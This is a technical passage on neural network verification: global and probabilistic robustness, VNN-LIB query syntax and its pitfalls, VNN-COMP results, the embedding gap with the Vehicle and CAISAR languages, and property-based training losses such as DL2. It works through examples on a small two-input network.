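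$$\big(x,\; \mathrm{clip}(x + t)\big),$$

where clip moves values below 0 up to 0 and values above 1 down to 1. This takes only minima and maxima, which ReLUs can compute, since

$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b.$$

The auxiliary network produces every pair of inputs within distance ε and no others. A second auxiliary network reads the outputs of the two copies and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the required relation holds. "Or" becomes a maximum and "and" becomes a minimum. For the example with the strip $|x_1 - x_2| \le 0.1$, let $\ell = x_1 - x_2$ and $\ell' = x'_1 - x'_2$. The number is

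$$\max\big(0.1 - |\ell|,\;\; 0.1 - |\ell'|,\;\; \min(\ell, \ell'),\;\; \min(-\ell, -\ell')\big).$$

The first two entries check whether the network abstains at $x$ or $x'$, and the others check whether both answers are A or both are B. For the pair (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the result is exactly 0, so the property holds. Raising ε to 0.11 allows the first auxiliary network to also produce (0.555, 0.445) and (0.445, 0.555). The result is then −0.01, so this pair is a counterexample.

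Boetius and Leue write down the weights of these auxiliary networks by hand, so the encoding is exact, whereas Xie and colleagues train their specification networks on examples. Boetius and Leue also use the method for Lipschitz continuity, where the second network must take the inputs as well as the outputs, and for a form of fairness that compares one copy for each value of the sensitive attribute. Their paper contains no experiments.

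Even an exact encoding checks the wrong property if the formula is misstated, as it is in one of their examples. They want to express monotonicity, meaning that output $j$ must not increase when input $i$ increases, but the printed formula covers all pairs with $x'_i \ge x_i$ and lets the other inputs differ. In the two-input network, $f_B$ never increases when only $x_1$ increases, so it should pass. But the formula also covers the pair (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9), where $f_B$ rises from 0 to 0.3 because $x_2$ has changed, and this counts as a violation. Only an output that ignores all inputs except $x_i$ could satisfy the printed formula. Requiring $x'_k = x_k$ for every other input $k$ corrects it.

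### The sizes of network verified so far

In 2017, according to Boetius and Leue, researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time. The networks that Athavale and colleagues checked in 2024 had up to 50 neurons by their own description, and in their 2026 paper they put the limit of that method at 15 ReLUs. The method uses the verifier Marabou, which does not support softmax, so they replaced softmax with a piecewise linear approximation. The bound on the approximation's error is 0 for two classes, 1/3 for five, and 1/2 for ten. This bound has to be subtracted from the confidence threshold, so with five classes, a guarantee for confidences above 0.9 requires a proof for approximate confidences above roughly 0.57.

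Other researchers search for the threshold itself. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that computes the smallest confidence above which a given kind of input change cannot alter the predicted class. It tightens upper and lower bounds on this value as it runs, so the bounds are valid even if a user stops it early. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) also determines such confidence values for networks built from logic gates.

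The 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, TwoSafe, gains most of its speed by keeping track of the difference between the two copies. Suppose an input ranges over [0, 1] in both copies. If the verifier forgets that the two values are linked, it has to assume that they may differ by 1, although the property allows only 0.1. TwoSafe writes them as

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b',$$

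with $a$, $b$ and $b'$ between −1 and 1. The shared term $a$ cancels in the difference, which is $0.05(b - b')$ and so never exceeds 0.1. As the authors prove, the two formulas produce exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that are at most 0.1 apart. TwoSafe then carries bounds on both values and on their difference through the network, layer by layer.

If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe divides the problem by splitting the range of $a$. This gives the overlapping ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every close pair falls into at least one of them. Cutting the whole range at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair 0.48 and 0.53, because the two values are on opposite sides of the cut.

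The table lists the lowest confidence thresholds for which TwoSafe found a proof within two hours:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Region | ε | Confidence required of one input | Confidence required of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | whole box | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle detection at CERN | 16 | 80 | whole box | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | part of the box | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
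| Human activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | whole box | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | whole box | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

A network with 500 ReLUs is remarkably large for a proof over all pairs of inputs in a 561-dimensional space. But each sensor value has a range of 2, so ε = 0.001 allows a change of only 0.05% of that range. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property. It ran out of memory on the stricter property, but the same counterexample refutes that one too. The network was also easier to verify than most because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights.

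In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with larger networks of up to 9,518 neurons. Their tool SABRE also tracks differences between the copies and splits a problem by whether such a difference is positive or negative. SABRE and the approximate verifier it starts from together solved 319 of 817 problems. For images, the "global" property applies only when $x$ and $x'$ both lie in a small box around one given picture, where no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256, or about 0.05. A local robustness check often covers a region of that size. The property also limits how much one score can change but places no condition on the class.

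These limits apply to checking a network that has already been trained. Leino and colleagues avoid them by constructing the network so that the property holds for any weights, as long as the Lipschitz bounds are correct. They applied this construction to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with a network that took hours to train. The networks built with a global guarantee are therefore far larger than those for which anyone has proved one after training.

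### Replacing "for all" with a probability

Mangal and colleagues weaken the property in a different way. Outside of attacks, they argue, some inputs are so unlikely that a failure there is acceptable. Let $D$ be the probability distribution of the inputs in use. With α for the permitted probability of failure, their definition of probabilistic robustness is

$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim D}\Big(\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \;\Big|\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

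The property requires the Lipschitz condition to hold for nearly all pairs of randomly drawn inputs that are close together. One can replace the Lipschitz condition with the requirement that the network assign both inputs the same class.

The ordinary robustness score of a data set already contains a probability, because it gives the share of random pictures around which every small change is harmless. Mangal and colleagues let the change be random too. The difference shows in the two-input network at (0.8, 0.4), where the answer is A. Add independent noise to both inputs, uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, and cut off values above 1. The class changes when the noise $u_1, u_2$ satisfies

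$$u_2 - u_1 > 0.4.$$

The possible values of $(u_1, u_2)$ form a square with sides of length 0.5 and area 0.25. The values that change the class form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 0.1 and area 0.005. The probability of a changed class is $0.005/0.25 = 2\%$, so the network passes with α = 0.05. The "for all" property with ε = 0.25 is false, and (0.55, 0.65) is a counterexample.

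To estimate such a probability for a real network, Mangal and colleagues build the product of two copies of the network and work backwards from the violation to find regions that together contain every violating pair of inputs. They then sample only within these regions and weight the results by each region's probability. This helps when failures are rare, because ordinary sampling would need billions of draws to find a one-in-a-billion failure. The result is an estimate, not a proof, because it comes from samples. As of 2019, they had not tested the algorithm.

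The description of the algorithm also does not mention a division that the definition requires. The probability in the definition is conditional on the pair being close, so the algorithm has to divide the probability of a close, violating pair by the probability of a close pair. Without this division, nearly every image network would pass, because two random pictures are almost never close to each other.

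Plain random testing, which Chaudhary and colleagues used for language models, is cruder but scales to networks of any size. If 3,000 random changes to the input leave the class unchanged, the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the probability that a random change alters the class, with 95% confidence. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also treats robustness to perturbations as a probabilistic property.

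### The choice of the distribution

The 2% for the two-input network depends on the two noise values being independent. Suppose each is still uniform between −0.25 and 0.25, but a change in the lighting moves both by the same amount. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ then stays the same, except where the cut-off at 1 applies, which doesn't change the class here. The class therefore never changes. If one value always rises by as much as the other falls, the difference changes by twice the noise, and the class changes with a probability of 10%. Someone who measured each input separately would see the same distribution of noise in all three cases.

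An engineer can measure the joint distribution $D$ for a sensor with well-studied errors, but for pictures of streets somebody has to choose it, usually the developer whose network is being examined. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, and believe that the result is still informative. But pairs of pictures within a small ε of each other almost never occur in any data set, so data can neither confirm nor refute the probabilities $D$ assigns to them.

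An average can also hide whether failures are concentrated on particular people. A failure rate of 2% may mean that every picture fails for one change in fifty, or that 2% of the pictures fail for nearly all changes. If those 2% are the pictures of people in wheelchairs, the network meets a limit of α = 0.05 but is still useless to them. A separate limit for each group would help, but someone has to name the groups first.

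An attacker doesn't draw from $D$. Someone who knows the weights of the two-input network can compute (0.55, 0.65) directly, and the change succeeds every time. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can add random noise. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2%, so the chance of at least one success in 35 attempts is more than 50%.

As the number of input dimensions grows, deliberate changes affect the output increasingly more than random changes of the same size. Suppose the margin is an affine function of 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and equals 100ε at some picture. Independent uniform noise of up to ε per pixel mostly cancels out. The resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of about 16ε, so the probability that the noise reduces the margin to zero is less than one in a billion. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change so that all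 784 add up can change the class by moving each pixel slightly more than ε/8.

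## Writing the property in a language that a verifier can read

A verifier takes two files, one with the network and one with a query. To write the query, the user translates the formulas of the earlier sections into the verifier's language and negates the property to be proved. Some mistakes in this translation are dangerous because they make the verifier report a proof of a false property.

### From formula to query

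Take again the two-input network with the scores $f_A = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $f_B = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Around the input (0.8, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the property is

$$\forall x.\;\; x_1 \in [0.7, 0.9] \,\land\, x_2 \in [0.3, 0.5] \;\Rightarrow\; f_A(x) > f_B(x).$$

The user first exports the network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the standard input format for current verifiers. The file fixes the order of the inputs and outputs, and the query refers to them by position. Here `X_0` and `X_1` are the inputs, `Y_0` is the score of A, and `Y_1` is the score of B.

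The precondition becomes four bounds. The user then negates the postcondition, because verifiers, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, search for an input with

$$P(x) \land \neg Q(f(x)).$$

The opposite of "A scores higher than B" is "B scores at least as high as A". In VNN-LIB, the query language that most verifiers share, the assertions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.7))
(assert (<= X_0 0.9))
(assert (>= X_1 0.3))
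(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The operator comes before its arguments, so the last line means $Y_1 \ge Y_0$. If the verifier finds an input that satisfies all the assertions at once, it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and gives the input as a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, it returns "unsat", and the property is proved. The correct result for this query is "unsat", because A's lead never falls below 0.2 in the box.

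### Queries that give a false proof

Suppose the user forgets the negation and writes `(> Y_0 Y_1)` in the last line. The verifier immediately returns an input such as (0.8, 0.4), and the user notices the mistake because the network classifies that input correctly. But in the box around (0.4, 0.8), the network always answers B. If the data set labels (0.4, 0.8) as A, the query without the negation has no solution, and "unsat" looks like a proof that the network always answers A.

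Negating a condition with several parts is harder. Give the network a third class C with the constant score 0.3. The answer is A if A beats both B and C, so a counterexample is an input where B *or* C scores at least as high as A:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

At (0.7, 0.5) the score of A is 0.2, so C wins and the property is false. But writing the two comparisons as separate assertions joins them with "and", so the verifier searches for an input where B and C both match A. B never does in this box, so the answer is "unsat". VNN-LIB has "and" and "or" but no "not", so the user has to work out the negation before writing the file.

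An equals sign can also matter, because it determines whether a tie can satisfy the query. With ε = 0.2, the tie at (0.6, 0.6) satisfies the query with `(>= Y_1 Y_0)`, but the query with `(> Y_1 Y_0)` is unsatisfiable.

An error in the precondition alone can cause a false proof. If the user swaps two bounds and requires $X_0 \ge 0.9$ and $X_0 \le 0.7$, no input qualifies, and the verifier returns "unsat" for every network and every postcondition. The same happens if the user tries to cover two separate boxes by writing the bounds of both as plain assertions, since no input lies in both boxes. A quick test is to delete the output condition and run the query again. The result must then be "sat", because any input in the box is a solution.

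### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the common language of solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic. Its first version has no vectors or reusable definitions, so the condition $\|x - x^*\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ has to be written as two bounds for each pixel value. This takes 1,568 lines for an MNIST digit and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 photograph with three colour values per pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues say that one complete robustness specification takes a couple of thousand lines.

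The file also contains only the results of adding and subtracting ε, not ε itself or the original picture. A script has to write these files, one for each picture, and for the 10,000 test digits of MNIST the bounds alone fill more than 15 million lines. If the script subtracts ε twice or reads the wrong picture, someone looking at the numbers is unlikely to notice.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes four faults in the first version of VNN-LIB. It has no formal syntax, so developers wrote parsers that accept different variants. It covers only a single network with one input and one output. It has no types, so a user cannot state whether the solver should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers a computer uses. It also has no semantics, that is, no exact rule for deriving the mathematical problem from the file, and without such a rule nobody can prove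 that a verifier answers the query correctly.

Researchers disagree even about what arithmetic version 1.0 supports. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Because the language had no definition, both may be right about the tools they had in mind.

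Users worked around the limits by changing the network. One benchmark checks whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula, which requires comparing outputs with inputs. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a layer that evaluates the formula. Another benchmark, on power grids, needs sines and cosines, so its designers built those into the network too. For properties of two networks, users merged the two files into one. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a file that nobody deploys, and that it cannot reuse results about one copy of a network for the other.

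### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt asked for comments on a new version in July 2025 and announced its release on the *vnn-list* mailing list on 14 December. The paper by Roy and colleagues, including Daggitt, followed in May 2026.

A formal semantics for VNN-LIB is hard to define because the meaning of a query depends on an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. SMT-LIB does not have this difficulty, since an SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

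Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. They call such a list, once somebody has filled it in, a network theory, $\Psi$. It must provide

- the types of number, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the values that belong to each type;
- a rule for which inputs and outputs a network has, and of what type and shape;
- the function that each network computes, including the values at its inner nodes;
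- the meaning of comparison, addition and multiplication for each type.

Everything else in the standard refers to $\Psi$, so when a new version of ONNX adds a type of number, only $\Psi$ changes and VNN-LIB stays the same. The verifier reads the ONNX version from the network file and must report an error if a query combines files of different versions. This design does not remove the gap in ONNX. A working group has been developing a semantics for part of ONNX since 2024, but it has no release date yet. Until a semantics is available, the meaning of a query is exact except for the function that the network computes.

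A query now begins with its version number, then declares the networks and finally lists the assertions. After the version line, the example becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.9))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The number in brackets after `real` gives the shape, here a list of two numbers. The type `real` lets the verifier calculate as if the network used exact real numbers. For an image, `X[0,2]` is the pixel in the first row and third column. The bounds still take two assertions per pixel, so version 2.0 files are no shorter, but they are safer because a type checker can reject an index outside the picture or a network with the wrong number of outputs. The checker cannot detect a swap between two inputs of the same type and shape, because the query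 matches them to the ONNX file by their order.

The type rules require both sides of a comparison to have the same type. They also forbid a comparison without any variable, such as $0 \le 1$, because nothing determines its type.

A query can also declare a network several times. The next one states that in the two-input example, the score of A changes by more than 0.2 between two inputs at most 0.1 apart:

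```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))
(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] V[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.2))
```

The correct answer is "unsat" because the score has Lipschitz constant 2. With 0.19 in the last line, the answer is "sat", and the inputs (0.8, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.5) are one example. Checking the difference in one direction is enough because the two inputs can be swapped. Boetius and Leue needed an auxiliary network to generate pairs of nearby inputs, but here four lines of arithmetic replace it. The `equal-to` line specifies that both declarations refer to the same file, so the verifier can transfer bounds from one copy to the other.

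A query can use `isomorphic-to` for networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The two networks can also use different number types, which is useful for comparing a network with a compressed version that calculates with integers. But both sides of a comparison need the same type, so the query cannot directly compare a floating-point output with an integer one. Declaring both networks with the type `real` avoids this problem but ignores the rounding that makes the two networks differ.

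A query can also refer to values inside the network by their names in the ONNX file. This allows a query to express the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues, or Cheng and colleagues' property of the last layers of a steering network.

The semantics fits in one line. Let $N$ be the declared networks, $M$ the files that belong to them and $A$ the assertions. The query is true if

$$\exists X.\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![ a ]\!]_{\Delta(N, M, X)}.$$

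$X$ stands for the values of all the inputs. $\Delta$ runs the networks on $X$ and records the value of every declared variable, and $[\![ a ]\!]$ is the truth value of assertion $a$ for those values. A query contains a single "there is", which ranges only over inputs. A robustness property begins with "for all", so its negation fits this form. A property of the form "for every $x$ there is an $x'$" cannot be written as a single query.

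Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language whose type checker verifies mathematical proofs. The type checker ensures that the syntax, types and semantics are consistent, and other researchers can build on the Agda version to prove that a verifier or compiler treats queries correctly. The type checker does not check the paper's prose or examples, one of which names a network `f-copy` even though the paper's grammar does not allow hyphens in names.

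### The annual competition

Verifiers have competed in VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a query and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then gets 100 points for that benchmark, and the others get a proportional share.

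Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, one of which withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and the extended track had 9.

At least ten of these 25 benchmarks test local robustness. Six change the pixels of a picture within given bounds: two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), the CORA benchmark, vision transformers, traffic signs and the large network VGG-16. Four use other perturbation sets: small camera movements, digits that a generative model has slanted, rewritten sentences, and picture changes after which an object detector must still find the same object. Two further benchmarks mix robustness with other properties. The rest include ACAS Xu, database indexes,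 controller stability, and artificial problems designed to expose errors in the verifiers.

A query can lose much of the original property, as it does in MetaRoom, a benchmark with camera movements. The camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. MetaRoom records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the query contains only these ranges, with no mention of a camera. The ranges form a box that includes countless pictures that no movement of the camera produces.

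In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, since Stony Brook and Vanderbilt each entered two. Ladner and colleagues give these places:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 |
| Bright | – | 7 |
| n2v | – | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 |
| ACT | – | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 |
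| SobolBox | 7 | 12 |
| Agate | – | 13 |

Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Its rank is good evidence that it is fast but weaker evidence that it is correct. Nobody knows the true answer for most instances, so the judges can penalize a false "unsat" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

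The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances. Of these, 2,227 (62%) come from the previous year's ten robustness benchmarks and a new one of the same kind, and 1,080 of those are rewritten sentences. The instances are not a fair sample of pictures. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark, for example, removed instances for which an attack succeeded or a simple method found a proof. The share of instances that a tool solves therefore does not show how robust such networks usually are.

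All regular benchmarks came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and tools used the older one when they encountered something they did not support. Only four extended benchmarks, with 50 instances each, required version 2.0. Their names refer to monotonicity, isomorphic networks, non-linear arithmetic and networks with several kinds of input.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that fell slightly outside the specified bounds, which in effect enlarged the box. In the two-input network with ε = 0.199, the box around (0.8, 0.4) ends just before the tie at (0.6, 0.6), so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.001, the tie counts as a counterexample, so one tool could prove the property while another earned points for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to meet the bounds exactly. A counterexample whose outputs miss the required condition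 by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but the judges do not count it against a tool that claims a proof.

### The embedding gap

Engineers think in units such as metres and seconds, but a query uses the numbers that enter the network. These often differ because developers usually rescale measurements before training, and the ONNX file often leaves out that step. Cordeiro and colleagues call the problem of connecting the physical quantities to the network's inputs the embedding gap.

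They describe the complete program as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$. The function $e$ turns a measurement into network inputs, $f$ is the network, $u$ turns its output back into something meaningful, and $s$ is the surrounding program. The aim is to prove a property $\Psi$ (no relation to the network theory) of the whole program. The proof has three parts, with a property $\Xi$ of the network and a property $\Phi$ in terms of the problem:

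$$\begin{aligned}
&\Xi(f), \\
&\forall g.\;\; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \\
&\forall h.\;\; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).
\end{aligned}$$

A verifier proves the first lemma. The other two hold for every network, so after retraining one only has to run the verifier again.

Daggitt and the other developers of Vehicle illustrate this with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres to either side of its centre. A sensor measures the car's sideways position once per second, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading $r'$ and the previous reading $r$, and returns a change $y$ in the sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per second from one step to the next. The property $\Psi$ is that the car never leaves the road.

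Let $p$ and $p'$ be the previous and current positions. If nothing changed, the car would repeat its last movement and arrive at $p' + (p' - p) = 2p' - p$. With steering and a change $w$ in the wind, the next position is

$$2p' - p + y + w, \qquad |w| \le 1.$$

Replacing the positions by the readings introduces an error of at most $2 \cdot 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The developers require, as the property $\Phi$,

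$$|r'| \le 3.25 \,\land\, |r| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; -1.25 < y + 2r' - r < 1.25.$$

The next position is then less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres, which meets the precondition for the following step. By induction, a car whose first two positions are on the road stays on the road. This is the third lemma, an invariant argument in Turing's style, and it depends on the network only through $\Phi$.

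For the second lemma one needs the scaling. The software maps readings between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1:

$$X_0 = \frac{r' + 4}{8}, \qquad X_1 = \frac{r + 4}{8}.$$

A reading of −3.25 becomes $0.75/8 = 0.09375$, and 3.25 becomes $7.25/8 = 0.90625$. Solving for the readings gives $r' = 8X_0 - 4$ and $r = 8X_1 - 4$, so

$$y + 2r' - r = y + 16X_0 - 8X_1 - 4.$$

Adding 4 to all parts of the postcondition produces the property $\Xi$:

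$$0.09375 \le X_0, X_1 \le 0.90625 \;\Rightarrow\; 2.75 < y + 16X_0 - 8X_1 < 5.25.$$

The negation has two cases, which make two queries with the same input bounds:

$$y + 16X_0 - 8X_1 \le 2.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y + 16X_0 - 8X_1 \ge 5.25.$$

The property is proved if both are unsatisfiable. Few people would realise that these numbers describe a car on a road, so an error would be hard to spot.

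Suppose someone scales the bounds correctly but leaves the output condition as $-1.25 < y + 2X_0 - X_1 < 1.25$. A network that computes $y = X_1 - 2X_0$ passes, because the expression is always 0. If the car is at 3 metres twice in a row and the sensor reads 3.25 both times, both scaled inputs are 0.90625 and $y$ is about −0.91. If the wind then increases by 1, the next position is $3 - 0.91 + 1 = 3.09$ metres, which is off the road even though the verifier's proof is valid.

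Other inputs are harder to express. Cordeiro and colleagues consider a yes-or-no input that the program encodes as 0 or 1. A query can require $X = 0$ or $X = 1$, but each such alternative makes verification take much more computation, and twenty of them give about a million combinations. The usual shortcut is to require $0 \le X \le 1$. As with the box around an 8-bit picture, a counterexample may then be an input that never occurs, such as $X = 0.97$.

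### Vehicle and CAISAR

Two specification languages let people write the property at a higher level and leave the queries to a compiler. In Vehicle, the requirement on the car looks roughly like this:

```
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4) / 8

safe = forall r .
  (forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25) =>
  -1.25 < steer (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * r ! 0 - r ! 1 < 1.25
```

The symbol `!` selects an entry of a list, and `steer` is the network. The user writes in metres and states the scaling once. The compiler negates the formula, eliminates the readings and writes both queries. It can also turn the formula into a training objective and export the proved property to Agda, where one can prove the third lemma.

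The inner `forall` ranges over two positions, so the compiler can replace it with a list of conditions. The outer `forall` ranges over infinitely many readings, which the verifier has to search. For a data set, `foreach` produces a separate result for each picture instead of one for the whole set, so a user learns which pictures are robust.

CAISAR, the other language, builds on WhyML, a language for proving ordinary programs correct. It also has "for all" and can define robustness once for every network and data set. The comparison follows the 2025 account by Cordeiro and colleagues:

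| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | over numbers, vectors and positions, also inside functions that take other functions as arguments | over numbers and vectors, in a first-order language |
| Length of a vector | part of its type, so the compiler rejects a mismatch | a condition that the user writes into the formula |
| Data sets | loaded when needed, with the number of pictures inferred | loaded when needed, for example from a CSV table |
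| Scaling and problem space | compiled into the query | no support |
| Verifiers | few, and only one at a time | all the leading ones |

Cordeiro and colleagues explicitly say that CAISAR supports properties of several networks. They also write that both languages solve the problems of VNN-LIB 1.0, which include its lack of direct support for such properties. A compiler that targeted version 1.0 still had to merge the networks into one file, but with version 2.0 it can pass them on directly.

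For the car, Vehicle is the better choice because the hard parts are the scaling and the proof about the road. CAISAR is better for checking the same robustness property on many networks with several verifiers.

Vehicle can bridge the embedding gap only if the user can write down $e$. For the car, $e$ is an addition followed by a division by 8. For a network that detects pedestrians, $e$ would have to map a street scene to pixel values, and that mapping depends on the lens, the sensor and the weather. A compiler can handle the final rescaling of pixel values, but the user still has to state the property in terms of pixels.

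## Keeping the property the same in training, verification and deployment

A developer may write a robustness property only once, but training, verification and deployment each treat it differently. Training turns the formula into a loss, a number that the training program can lower step by step. A verifier treats the formula as a statement about real numbers. The deployed program does not use the formula and calculates with numbers of limited precision. A network can therefore reach a loss of zero and still fail verification, or pass verification and still violate the property in use.

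### Turning a formula into a loss

Training on data alone seldom produces a robust network, so Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, add the property itself to the training objective. They translate a formula into a loss that is never negative and is zero exactly when the formula is true:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $t \le t'$ | $\max(t - t', 0)$ |
| $t \ne t'$ | a fixed number $\xi > 0$ if $t = t'$, otherwise 0 |
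| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) + L(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)$ |

The loss of a comparison is the amount by which it fails. A sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if at least one is. DL2 treats $t < t'$ as "$t \le t'$ and $t \ne t'$". It has no rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula until no "not" is left. For example, "not $t \le t'$" becomes $t' < t$.

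Take the two-input network with the scores $f_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $f_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The loss for "A scores at least as high as B" is

$$\max(f_B - f_A,\, 0) = \max(x_2 - x_1,\, 0).$$

At (0.8, 0.4) it is 0. At (0.55, 0.65), where B wins, it is 0.1.

Training lowers this number by changing the weights. At (0.55, 0.65), the loss has slopes of 0.55 and 0.65 with respect to the two weights of $f_B$, which are −1 and 1. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to −1.055 and 0.935, and the score of B falls from 0.1 to 0.0275. A second step brings the score to 0, so the loss is also 0.

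But the score of A is also 0 at this input, so the two classes tie. "A scores at least as high as B" is true, while "A scores higher than B" is false, so a verifier that checks the strict version will return this input as a counterexample. The strict version has a loss of ξ at the tie, but ξ is a constant, so its gradient is zero and gives training no direction to follow. Developers can require a margin in training, such as $f_A \ge f_B + 0.05$, but that would not help at this input, because both ReLUs are off and small changes to the weights have no effect.

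### Searching for the worst input

The property covers every input in a box, but the loss so far is computed at only one input. For each training picture, DL2 therefore searches the box for an input that violates the property, then updates the weights to reduce the loss there. It searches by lowering the loss of the negated property with projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that reduces this loss fastest and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge.

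In the box of half-width 0.25 around (0.8, 0.4), the search starts at the centre, then lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by 0.06 at each step, visiting (0.74, 0.46), (0.68, 0.52), (0.62, 0.58) and (0.56, 0.64). At the last of these, B leads by 0.08, so the negated property is true, its loss is 0, and the search has no slope to follow. The worst input in the box is the corner (0.55, 0.65), where B leads by 0.1. This search only looks for a counterexample, although descriptions of DL2 often refer to the worst point.

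A signed value avoids the early stop. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) assigns each comparison the margin by which it holds, which is negative if the comparison fails, and translates "and" into a minimum and "or" into a maximum. The value of "A scores at least as high as B" is then $f_A - f_B$. This is 0.4 at the centre of the box and −0.1 at the corner, so a search for the lowest value continues past zero to the corner.

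Fischer and colleagues keep the box out of the loss because including it makes the search harder. If the condition $\|x - x^*\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ stayed in the formula, the search would have to lower the sum of two terms: the distance by which $x$ lies outside the box and the lead of the correct class. When these terms differ greatly in size, as they can, the search tends to reduce one and make little progress on the other.

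### Why zero loss is not a proof

The network misclassifies only 2% of this box, so there is about a 36% chance that 50 random inputs from it all pass. In that case, the loss is zero at every tested input even though the property is false.

Following the gradient usually works better than random testing, but it can also fail. In the one-input example by Anderson and colleagues, class 1 leads by $1 - 3\max(0, x-1)$. A gradient search of the interval $[-1, 2]$ that starts at the centre, $x = 0.5$, never moves because the slope there is zero. It finds a lead of 1 and misses $x = 2$, where class 1 trails by 2.

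One property in DL2 requires the probability of the right class to stay above a threshold throughout an L∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, training with this property raised the share of images for which a search found no violation from 0% to 99.95%, while accuracy on unchanged images stayed at 92.18%. On MNIST and on images of clothes, the share rose from 0% to more than 99.9%. Casadio and colleagues call this share "constraint security" and distinguish it from the share of balls for which the property is proved and the share of random points that satisfy it. An attack may find violations that random sampling misses, or the reverse, but only a proof covers every point in the ball.

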